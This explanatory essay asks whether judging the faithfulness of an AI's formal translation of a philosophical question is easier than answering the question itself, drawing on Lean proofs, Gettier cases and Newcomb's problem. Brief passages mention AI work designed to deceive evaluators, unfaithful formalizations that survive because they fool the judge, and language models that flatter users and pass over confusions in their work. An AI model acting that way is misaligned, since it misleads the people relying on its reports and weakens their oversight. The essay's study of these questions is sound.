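# Is it easier to judge whether a formalization is faithful than to answer the philosophical question?

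## What does it mean to hand a philosophical question to an AI by formalizing it?

Formalization means translating an informal question, concept or argument into a language with exact rules, and the word also refers to the resulting translation. Philosophers have done this by hand since the nineteenth century, when Gottlob Frege built the first modern logic. AI systems can now do it too, and they can also prove things about the results. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *AIPROVER* that Anthropic's model Claude took eleven days to write a complete, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove.

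Some people would like to use formal proof to answer philosophical questions. An AI translates the question into a sentence in a formal language, then proves or refutes it, and a computer checks the proof. People only judge whether the sentence means what the question meant. As Brando Miranda (2026) writes in *Asking the Right Question*: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda writes mostly about mathematics, but he thinks the approach extends much further. He sees no reason in principle why a rich enough formal language could not express values, relationships or even love.

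This helps with philosophy only if people are more reliable at judging whether the formal sentence is faithful to the question than at answering the question themselves. Otherwise, they would do better to skip the proof and answer the question directly.

### The four steps on a small example

If every action aims at some good, does it follow that there is one good at which every action aims? Logicians agree that it does not, though readers disagree about whether Aristotle makes this inference at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The logicians' agreement makes the question a convenient example for illustrating the whole plan.

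1. Someone asks the informal question, in ordinary words, as above.
2. The AI writes a formal statement: the exact sentence, with its definitions, that a proof is meant to establish or refute. Here it might run: for any collection of actions, any collection of goods and any relation "aims at" between them, if each action aims at some good, then some good is such that every action aims at it. In the language Lean this fits on one line: `∀ (A G : Type) (aims : A → G → Prop), (∀ a, ∃ g, aims a g) → ∃ g, ∀ a, aims a g`.
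3. The AI looks for a proof or a refutation and writes it for a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks every step of a formal proof. This statement is false, and a tiny counterexample refutes it. Let there be two actions, taking medicine and playing the flute, and two goods, health and pleasure. Medicine aims only at health and flute-playing only at pleasure. Each action has its good, and no good serves both.
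4. A person reads the formal statement, without reading the proof, and gives a faithfulness judgment, a verdict on whether the statement is faithful. A formal statement is faithful when settling it settles the informal question it stands for.

Even in this simple example, the line of Lean above has a defect, because "any collection" includes an empty one. In a world with no actions and no goods, "each action aims at some good" is trivially true because there are no actions to fail, while "some good has every action aiming at it" is false because there are no goods. The statement is therefore false for a reason unrelated to the original question. An AI could submit that refutation instead of the one about medicine and flutes, and Lean would correctly accept it. The person who asked would still not know whether the inference holds when there is at least one action. Requiring at least one action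 fixes the defect, but the reader at step four has to notice that this requirement is missing.

A second mistake is possible even when nothing is wrong with the formal statement. The counterexample shows only that the premise does not imply a single highest good, but a reader might take it as proof that no such good exists. The repaired statement faithfully captures the question of whether a highest good follows from the premise, but not the question of whether there is one. To judge whether the statement is faithful, readers therefore have to know which question they were asking.

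When an AI does step two, researchers call it autoformalization. The term originally meant the automatic translation of mathematics into proof assistants, and according to *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025), it has no widely agreed definition outside that use. Here it means formalization of any subject by an AI system.

### What a person might be checking

People who say a computer has "verified" an argument can mean quite different checks, and much of the confusion about the plan comes from treating these checks as the same.

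Checking a proof means checking that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules. A small core program inside the proof assistant, the kernel, does this mechanically, so the length of the proof matters much less than it would to a human referee. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, he released about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The non-profit that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Proof checkers have had bugs, though. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean wrongly accepted because of a gap in its kernel. The developers fixed the gap within an hour of the report, according to an August postmortem by Lean's creator, Leonardo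 de Moura, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A kernel bug lets a false statement pass as proved. Faithfulness is a separate problem, because even a flawless proof doesn't show that the formal statement expresses the question someone meant to ask.

Checking the statement means making the faithfulness judgment of step four, and the kernel can't help with that. Lean's reference manual tells users who want to test a proof they don't trust to write the statement in a separate file first, and to trust or manually validate that everything in this file has the intended meaning. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask of any proof "verified in Lean", and Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to the Riemann proof. They are whether the statement is the right one, whether the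 code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Software can do most of the checking for the last three. The first was easy to answer for Alpöge's proof, because it used a one-line definition that was already in Lean's shared library and that he had not written. The Lean and Mathlib communities could therefore certify "both the statement and the proof", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

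OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also passed Lean, and members of the community ran it through their own checkers. But Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes a continuing argument over whether the proof answers the original question. So even in mathematics, where terms have long had exact definitions, a perfect proof may not settle that argument.

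The remaining check is whether a proof in words matches the formal proof. Jana and colleagues separate this from checking the statement. They call a formal statement semantically correct if it states exactly the original theorem under the same definitions, without adding assumptions or dropping conditions. They call a formal proof faithful if it also follows the strategy and intermediate steps of the proof in words. They leave both judgments to a human or machine judge, because Lean checks the formal proof only against the formal theorem.

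How much it matters that the formal proof matches the original argument depends on what someone wants to know. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true can ignore the match, since any valid proof of a faithful formal statement will do. The match matters a lot to someone who wants to know whether a particular philosopher's argument works. An AI may silently replace a bad step in the argument with a good one, producing a proof that checks even though the philosopher's own argument fails. Jana and colleagues cite a benchmark, FaithformBench, on which such repairs were pervasive.

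### Why anyone wants this

Formalizing a philosophical question is attractive because formal proofs have an accepted test. Two mathematicians who disagree about whether a formal proof is valid can settle the disagreement by running a proof checker, whereas philosophers have no comparable way to settle a disagreement about free will.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether AI systems could take over research on keeping AI safe. He expects this to go best where people can tell good work from bad, as experiments let them do in biology and physics and formal methods let them do in mathematics. He calls work "conceptual research" if people can evaluate it neither through strong empirical feedback nor through formal methods, and so can only think about it and argue. His standard examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debate.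 The definition depends on how people evaluate the work, not on how clever someone had to be to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual leap, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because predictions and mathematics could test it.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He grants that philosophy has made progress and that analytic philosophers often agree on what counts as a good argument or a forceful objection, though they agree much less on the answers. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he suggests that philosophy may be worse off than the other conceptual fields. Moral philosophers never get the kind of feedback that forecasters get from checking old forecasts against what happened, and even universal agreement on an ethical view wouldn't show that it was right.

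Because the definition of "conceptual" depends on the available tests, a question can in principle stop being conceptual once someone finds a formal method that applies to it. The four-step plan attempts this, but it seems to succeed for only part of the work. Although a machine can check the proof, judging whether the formalization is faithful remains a conceptual task. No experiment shows that a definition of "free" captures what people meant when they asked whether they were free, and a proof could show it only by relying on a further definition that would also need judging. Carlsmith lists efforts to formalize notions of agency among his examples of conceptual research. The plan therefore swaps one conceptual task for another, in the hope that the new one is easier. This hope is a version of the verification-generation asymmetry, the claim that checking a proposed solution is easier than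 producing one.

Miranda's case for the plan doesn't quite establish that judging a formalization's faithfulness is easier than answering the philosophical question. He argues that checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, which is plainly true for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is short and the proof runs to hundreds of pages. But while a mathematician's alternative is to read the proof, a philosopher's is to answer the question directly, so the faithfulness judgment has to be easier than that.

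### How good the judgments have to be

A little arithmetic makes the comparison exact. Let *p* be the share of the AI's proposed formalizations that are faithful. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of unfaithful formalizations that the judge accepts as faithful. Let *b* be the share of faithful formalizations that the judge wrongly rejects. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted formalization is faithful is

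*p*(1 − *b*) / ( *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* )

If *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, then 30 of every 100 proposed formalizations are faithful, and the judge accepts 24 of them. The judge also accepts 7 of the 70 unfaithful ones, so 24 of the 31 accepted formalizations, or 77%, are faithful. If the judge accepts unfaithful formalizations more often, with *a* = 0.4, and nothing else changes, it accepts 28 of them along with the same 24 faithful ones, and the faithful share drops to 46%.

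If either judge would answer the question correctly 60% of the time unaided, the careful judge does better by using the plan. The gullible judge would do better to answer directly, at least if every accepted but unfaithful formalization leads to a wrong answer. With these values of *p* and *b*, the two routes do equally well at a false acceptance rate of about 23%.

| *p* | *a* | *b* | Share of proposals accepted | Accepted ones that are faithful |
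|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 52% | 46% |
| 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 23% | 64% |
| 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 47% | 31% |

Wrong rejections do less damage here than wrong acceptances. A judge who rejects half of the faithful formalizations instead of a fifth still ends up at 68%, and mostly just has to look at more proposals before accepting one. The quality of the AI's proposals matters a good deal. The 0.18 in the table comes from ShadowBench, a benchmark of research-level mathematical statements cited by Jana and colleagues. There, 61.8% of the best agent's formalizations compiled in Lean but only 11.2% matched the original in meaning, so at most 18% of those that compiled were faithful. Philosophical questions are probably no easier to translate than theorems.

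Among other simplifications, the model assumes that every unfaithful formalization leads to a wrong answer. That is too pessimistic for yes-or-no questions, where an unfaithful formalization will sometimes give the right answer by luck. If that happened with half of them, the careful judge would be right 89% of the time and the gullible judge 73%, so even the gullible judge would beat 60%. The gullible judge falls below 60% only if unfaithful formalizations give the right answer less than about 26% of the time. Luck helps less when a question has many possible answers. It also leaves the person with a proof that doesn't bear on the question, which is little help to anyone who wanted to understand the matter.

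The model also assumes that *a* and *b* are constant across questions and proposals. This assumption would fail if a judge tended to accept formalizations that led to a conclusion the judge already liked. It would also fail under optimization pressure (training, selection or search that favors whatever a judge accepts), because the unfaithful formalizations that survive are the ones that fool the judge.

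This approach also assumes that a faithful formalization exists. Some questions may be too vague or confused to have one. For those, *p* is zero, and the judge is wrong whenever it accepts a formalization.

Even a faithful statement is useful only if somebody can settle it. Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer could list them, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. Perhaps more often, a proof exists but the AI fails to find it. This would only mean fewer answers if faithful and unfaithful statements were equally hard to settle, but unfaithful ones may well be easier, because assuming a bit too much or defining a term a bit too narrowly can make a hard statement provable. Suppose that the AI settles every unfaithful statement and only half of the faithful ones. The careful judge would then have 12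 faithful results and 7 unfaithful ones, so the faithful share would fall from 77% to 63%, barely ahead of the person who never used the plan.

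## Why might judging a formal statement be easier than answering the question?

The hope that people can judge formalizations of philosophical questions more easily than they can answer the questions draws on many cases where checking a solution is easier than producing it, and on a piece of mathematics. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives two such cases in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a sudoku may take an hour, but checking the finished grid takes a minute. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram but can quickly test it.

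### The analogy with NP problems

It can be hard to tell whether a logical formula, built from true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", is true for some choice of truth values. With 30 variables there are more than a billion choices, and in the worst cases every known method needs a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables. But checking that a given choice works only requires plugging in 30 values. *NP-Completeness and the Sweep of Complexity Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, uses this problem to introduce the class NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are much harder to find than to check.

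Jan Leike relied on this analogy in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he led alignment research at OpenAI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and Leike wanted AI to produce most of it while people concentrated on evaluating the results. He thinks evaluation is easier than generation in many areas besides formal problems. For example, people can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in and compare smartphones they could never build. His best-documented example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

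This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 63% of them, and committees that agree can both be wrong. Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't judge them without a laboratory, so many poor products are sold. He warns that work designed to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. His *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's research on supervising AI had focused on them for much of 2025. Judging whether a definition captures an idea is presumably one of these tasks.

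Bentham's Bulldog claims in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research organization Forethought, that people can recognize good philosophy even when they couldn't do it as well themselves. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did very good philosophy than to match him. The post proposes a training scheme based on this ability. Philosophers would grade AIs until some AIs were better at philosophy than they were, then those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward skill in reasoning and mostly ignore whether they agreed with the conclusion.

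That instruction makes the claim more plausible but less useful here. Many readers admire Parfit's arguments without knowing whether his conclusions are true, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled. Judging faithfulness requires more than judging skill, because an elegant definition of "free" is still unfaithful if it leaves out something the question was about.

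### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the analogy assumes what it is meant to show. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So if P and NP differ, we can conclude only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy.

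He then gives a problem where judging an answer is harder than producing one. The task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a program can just print one word and stop. But no method can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 with essentially the following argument. If such a method existed, someone could use it to write a program that takes any program as input, works out whether that program halts when run on its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the input program halts and stopping if it doesn't. When run on its own text, the new program would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is impossible.

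Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher and a well-known defender of the asymmetry, replied under Wentworth's post that the example shows only that borderline cases can be hard to check. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The supplier can make one that is twelve inches tall. If the supplier instead delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments, and some philosophy about what "tall" means, to decide whether it qualifies. But the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts, and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, can ask for one that more obviously halts.

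Wentworth answered that a customer has to notice a problem before sending a product back. Verification gets hard when it has to work on every possible input, including inputs chosen to fool the checker. He suspects that everyday experience misleads people here because they mostly outsource work that is easy to check. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

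Christiano didn't think delegation required catching every mistake. He thought it was difficult mostly because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. He thought a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that other AI systems could do that. He had looked at some results from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look. Wentworth replied that a flaw nobody can recognize would never appear on anyone's list of examples, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. Christiano gave a good response for software. A person who can't follow the argument that a program is insecure can watch someone break into it, but no such demonstration exists for a definition of free will.

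Some of the disagreement is about which claim is at stake. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that the slogan "verification is easier than generation" reflects a stronger belief, that verification is generally easy. The plan for philosophy needs a claim between these two, that we can judge faithfulness well enough to do better than we would by answering the question directly.

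A reader who is unsure about a definition can ask for a plainer one. This works quite well where a clearly faithful statement is available, and rejecting some good formalizations does fairly little harm, as the arithmetic of false acceptances showed. For the inference from "every action aims at some good" to a single highest good, a reader can ask for a version that requires at least one action and get something beyond reasonable dispute. It's much less clear that anyone could supply a clearly faithful definition for "Are we free?", because every definition on offer may be borderline.

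### What the verifier receives

Another commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the halting example leaves out half of what verification means. In the theory of NP, the verifier receives a solution together with evidence for it, called a certificate. The newsletter Computer Things explains that the certificate for halting can be a number of steps. The supplier states that the program halts within *N* steps, and the verifier runs it for *N* steps to check. *N* may be enormous, but the verifier can refuse anything that would take too long. There is no comparable certificate for the claim that a program runs forever. However many steps the verifier watches, the program might still stop at the next one, and for some programs no proof from a given set of axioms will settle whether they halt.

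How easily we can judge an AI's answer depends heavily on whether the AI can give good evidence for it. If it claims that a formal statement is provable, it can give the proof, but it is less obvious what evidence it could give that the statement is faithful.

### How long it took to learn to recognize a secure cipher

A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. From 1997 to 2000, the US government ran a public competition to choose a new standard cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Cryptographers submitted fifteen designs. Judging them could be very fast, as when rival teams found a serious weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the first public meeting about the candidates. Taken alone, the competition seems a good example of evaluation being easier than generation.

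But the people in that room knew what to look for, and their field had taken decades to learn it. The older American standard, DES, dates from the 1970s. Its designers apparently knew about one powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet about it. Mitsuru Matsui discovered another, linear cryptanalysis, eighteen years after DES was proposed as a standard. Before then, a reviewer could have examined a cipher carefully without realizing it was open to such an attack. If this learning counts as part of verification, verification probably took far more work than two Belgian cryptographers needed to design the winning cipher.

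Cryptographers are also still learning how secure AES is, and nobody has proved it secure. In 2026 Anthropic published *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, which describes a new attack on a version of the cipher with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten or more. A participant in a cryptography mailing-list thread, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, called the attack real and new, though far from practical. Cryptographers trust AES mainly because so many of them have tried and failed to break it. *Too Much Crypto* argues that this record is good enough to justify using fewer rounds.

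A defender of the asymmetry can correctly say that, at each stage, it was easier to recognize a given attack than to invent it. This helps a judge who has someone to supply the attacks, but a judge without them can remain confident in a wrong judgment for eighteen years.

### The statement is much shorter than the proof

Judging whether a formal statement is faithful may be easier than answering the philosophical question partly because there is so little to read. If Christiano is right that flaws are hard to find because they could be anywhere, they should be much easier to find in a short statement.

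Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows how far the space can shrink. Software checks its 17 million lines, and according to Hindustan Times, programmers have written Lean's checker in several programming languages so that the versions can cross-check each other. None of that work falls to the reader. The statement itself, slightly tidied from the version in Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, fits on a line:

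`∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1/2`

The statement means that wherever the zeta function is zero, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is one half. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while a function in Lean has to return something for every input. Mathlib's version returns an arbitrary number at 1, but that number isn't zero, so the condition is redundant here. Leaving out the clause about trivial zeros, however, would make the statement false, with −2 as a counterexample. A mathematician could spot any of this in a few minutes.

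The reader also has to trust `riemannZeta`, whose definition in Mathlib is longer and doesn't look much like the one in textbooks. But the reader can check the function without reading its definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes theorems that Mathlib now contains about it, including Euler's product formula and the fact that its value at 2 is π²/6. A badly wrong definition would be very unlikely to satisfy these. A stronger check is possible because the zeta function is the only function that equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for inputs with real part above 1 and is differentiable everywhere else except at 1. Mathlib has proofs that `riemannZeta` meets both conditions, so it must be the right function.

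Philosophical statements can be just as short, but a reader gets much less help with their definitions. Alpöge could rely on a definition that other people had written, but an AI that formalizes a question about freedom or knowledge will often have to write new ones. No theorem singles out the right definition of knowledge, because there is no agreed list of conditions that only knowledge could meet. So a short statement like "Knowledge is justified true belief" is quick to read but not necessarily easy to judge.

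### One counterexample is enough

Those five words are shorthand for a definition with three conditions. A person knows that something is true if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases against this definition.

In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and, without realizing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. So Smith's conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reasons for it. Yet hardly anyone would say he knew it, because he was right by luck.

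In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Suppose someone asks whether a person who correctly deduces something true from a justified belief always comes to know it. An AI defines knowledge in Lean as justified true belief and adds Gettier's own assumption that a belief correctly deduced from a justified belief is also justified. The answer "yes" then follows in a few lines, and Lean accepts the proof. But Gettier's case of Smith and the ten coins shows that the answer is "no", so the formal statement was unfaithful.

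The same definition would be harmless in a different statement. If the question is whether anyone can know something false, the definition gives the answer "no", and Gettier's cases don't change that answer. A counterexample has to affect the answer to the question asked to show that a formal statement is unfaithful.

Checking Gettier's cases takes a few minutes and no training. A reader has to agree that Smith doesn't know, but can judge that one story without a theory of knowledge. The cases are the strongest evidence in philosophy for the asymmetry, because they let us compare finding a flaw with recognizing it in the same definition. Versions of the three-part definition go back to Plato, who considered one and rejected it for other reasons, and Gettier found recent ones in the work of A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm. Historians disagree about how many philosophers in between held the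 definition. But the philosophers who accepted it were experts reading a very short statement, and they missed a flaw that a first-year student can see once someone describes it.

They hardly lacked intelligence, and similar cases were already in print. In the eighth century, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a desert traveler who takes a mirage for water, walks towards it and finds real water there. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1948 about a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock. He used the case to show that true belief isn't always knowledge, but it took another fifteen years for someone to use this kind of case against *justified* true belief and get the profession's attention. An AI that can produce thousands of candidate counterexamples might shorten such delays considerably. Christiano hopes AI critics will do roughly the same for software.

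### Why there is no certificate of faithfulness

A formal definition is right for a question if it gives the right verdict in every case that matters to the question. Someone can therefore show that a definition is wrong by describing a single such case where it gives the wrong verdict. Confirming that it is right requires going through all the cases or finding a general argument that covers them.

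Computer scientists put problems like this in a class called co-NP, in which "no" answers have short certificates. One example is whether a logical formula is true under *every* choice of truth values. A single choice that makes the formula false refutes it, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that always exists when the formula is true under every choice. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that safety questions about AI plans tend to be similar. Even if a plan contains no hidden harmful message, seeing the plan doesn't make that easy to verify.

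Confirming faithfulness is harder than the analogy suggests. A computer could check all of the roughly billion possibilities for a formula with 30 variables, but nobody can list all the cases that matter to a question about knowledge. A general argument that the formalization is faithful would have to start from some account of what knowledge is, and someone would then have to judge whether that account was faithful. The AI can't produce evidence of faithfulness just by doing more computation, as it could to find the step count of a halting program.

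The remaining method is the cryptographers', in which many people look for a counterexample, and their failure to find one is real evidence that the statement is faithful. Suppose that 30% of proposed formal statements are faithful, that no one ever raises a mistaken objection, and that each reader independently has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in an unfaithful statement. A statement that survives five readers is then 72% likely to be faithful, and one that survives ten is 94% likely. But suppose half of the unfaithful statements contain a flaw that no current reader would think of, like the one in the definition of knowledge before 1963. A statement that survives ten readers is then only 45% likely to be faithful, and more readers can't raise that above about 46%. People who use this method won't know which situation they are in.

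Wentworth made a closely related point in response to Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, which suggested that people might often be able to test a conceptual advance presented by an AI. Wentworth replied that he would most want to ask an AI doing research whether an analysis is missing any key conceptual piece. If the AI names one, he can usually check that it is right, but if it tells him the analysis looks good, he can't verify that nothing is missing. He says language models already put him in this position when they flatter him and pass over a basic confusion in his work.

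Carlsmith thought that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding back, this resembles the problem of getting good suggestions out of AI in any field, such as a new neural network design that people can then test. The comparison seems to fit the search for new ideas better than faithfulness. Users still have a working network if an AI fails to suggest a better one, but they may end up with a proof of the wrong answer if it fails to mention a missing condition in a definition. A reader in 1962 could have checked "justified true belief" word by word and found nothing to correct, because each of the three conditions was reasonable and the problem was the lack of a fourth that nobody had written down.

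## Does judging faithfulness already require knowing the answer?

To judge that a formal statement is faithful, a reader needs some idea of what would count as an answer to the original question, and philosophers often disagree about that. If they have to resolve the disagreement before they can choose a formalization, the proof can't help them resolve it.

This objection can't hold for every question. Mathematicians knew exactly what the Riemann Hypothesis meant long before Alpöge proved it in 2026. The objection is much more serious when the answer depends on how we define a word like "rational" or "free", and two reasonable-looking definitions lead to opposite answers.

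### Newcomb's problem

A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast this person's choice, and it is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. What is the rational choice?

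An AI might define the rational act as the one with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. But the definition has to specify which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the person performs the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

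Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* explains this rule as choosing the act you would be most pleased to hear you had performed. The rule favors taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory holds the contents of the boxes fixed, because nothing the person does now can change them. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

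Both calculations are trivial, and Lean would accept either. The only hard part is deciding which one formalizes "rational", and that was the original question. Whichever one the AI writes into its definition becomes a built-in answer, meaning a position on a contested question that is part of a formalism's construction and is not argued for. Formal models of AI agents can contain the same built-in answer.

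One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million dollars. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever it contained. These are arguments about what to do, and philosophers use them to choose between the definitions. A Stanford dissertation, *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), does this openly. It holds that the right advice here comes from the principle of dominance, which recommends an act that does better whatever the state of the world. It concludes that the problem is a counterexample to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which uses conditional probabilities.

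That is a sensible way to test a theory of rationality, but someone who chose a formalization this way would only get back from Lean the answer they started with. Suppose an AI offers a judge two definitions that lead to different answers, and exactly one is faithful. The judge accepts the one that supports the answer they already believe. If the judge would be right 60% of the time unaided, the definition they accept will be faithful 60% of the time. The plan hasn't made the judge more reliable, although a computer-checked proof may well make them more confident.

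Some writers think the two camps are answering different questions. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) describe the problem with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of some events depend on others. They show that the two recommendations assume different nets, one in which the prediction depends on the choice and one in which the choice depends on the prediction. *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* similarly argues that both positions are consistent and that the camps read the premises differently.

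If this is right, formalization has usefully separated two questions that people had treated as one. But someone standing in front of the boxes still has to choose. It also isn't clear that either net fits the story. On a natural reading, an earlier state of the person's mind leads to both the prediction and the choice, and neither net contains such a state. So people can also disagree about whether the nets are faithful.

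### Meno's question

Plato's *Meno* opens with Meno asking whether virtue can be taught. Socrates says he can't answer because he doesn't know what virtue is, so they look for a definition first, as the AI does in the four-step plan. After several definitions fail, Meno asks how Socrates can search for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it even if he found it.

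One answer is that people rarely start from nothing. *Meno's Paradox*, a university handout, gives the example of someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is and so can't tell whether it has 1,000 angles or 1,001. Meno, however, has plenty of beliefs about virtue. But Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that Meno's challenge is about people who do have such beliefs. Socrates used "not knowing at all" what virtue is to mean being unable to define it. He also insisted that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know its parts, such as justice, without first knowing the definition, which rules out everything Meno might have used to recognize the right definition.

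Ebrey contrasts this with looking for lost keys or for a proof in geometry. People who have lost their keys know what keys are, and people looking for a proof know which result they want and what counts as proving it. This contrast is a problem for the plan because Lean can check a proof, but someone must also be able to recognize a correct definition.

The modern version of the worry is the paradox of analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy* traces to the *Meno*. C. H. Langford named it in an essay for *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942). Suppose someone analyzes being a brother as being a male sibling. If "brother" and "male sibling" have the same meaning, the analysis seems to say only that a brother is a brother. If they have different meanings, the analysis is wrong. So it seems no analysis can be both correct and informative.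 Moore replied in the same volume that an analysis is about concepts and not just words, but he admitted, "I cannot give any clear solution to the puzzle".

A trivial definition would suit the plan very well, because readers could accept it at once and learn something from the proof instead. But if a correct definition has to be obvious to everyone who understands the word, a reader could reject any definition that left room for doubt. Moore argued in much this way in 1903 about the word "good". If someone defines the good as whatever causes pleasure, we can still sensibly ask whether what causes pleasure is good. Moore concluded that "good" can't mean this, and that any other definition would fail in the same way. If he was right, no formal statement that defines "good" in other terms is faithful. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to be sure he was right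 while the paradox has no clear solution.

### Using a word without being able to define it

The main reply to both paradoxes is that people can use a word correctly without being able to define it. Balaguer and Horgan, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Analysis*, say that ordinary speakers know explicitly what "bachelor" means, so the definition "unmarried man" is obvious to them, but know only implicitly what "free will" means, so a correct definition could surprise them. Speakers can still test a definition of free will, because they can judge whether someone acts freely in a particular case. If an AI defines free will as the ability to act according to your desires, a reader might test the definition by asking whether an addict who gives in to a craving acts freely.

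Langford's essay gives a simpler example. Most people can recognize a die or a sugar cube as a cube without using the number of its edges, and many of them have to count to find out that there are twelve.

Socrates' answer to Meno was that learning is recollecting what the soul already knows. Balaguer and Horgan need only the more modest claim that speakers already know how to use their words. That ability also let readers judge Gettier's cases without a theory of knowledge. They needed to know some answers about knowledge, but not the answer to the disputed question. If readers can test a definition on clear cases and then apply it to an unclear one, they can learn something new from a proof.

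This works only if the clear cases favor one definition over the others. Langford imagines someone who is good at sorting triangles into isosceles and not isosceles, but is baffled by an equilateral one. He thinks either "two or more equal sides" or "exactly two equal sides" would be a correct analysis of this person's vague idea. Equilateral triangles are isosceles under the first definition but not the second, and the person's skill at sorting triangles doesn't help us choose between them. Mathematicians can pick whichever definition is more useful, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought philosophers could often do the same.

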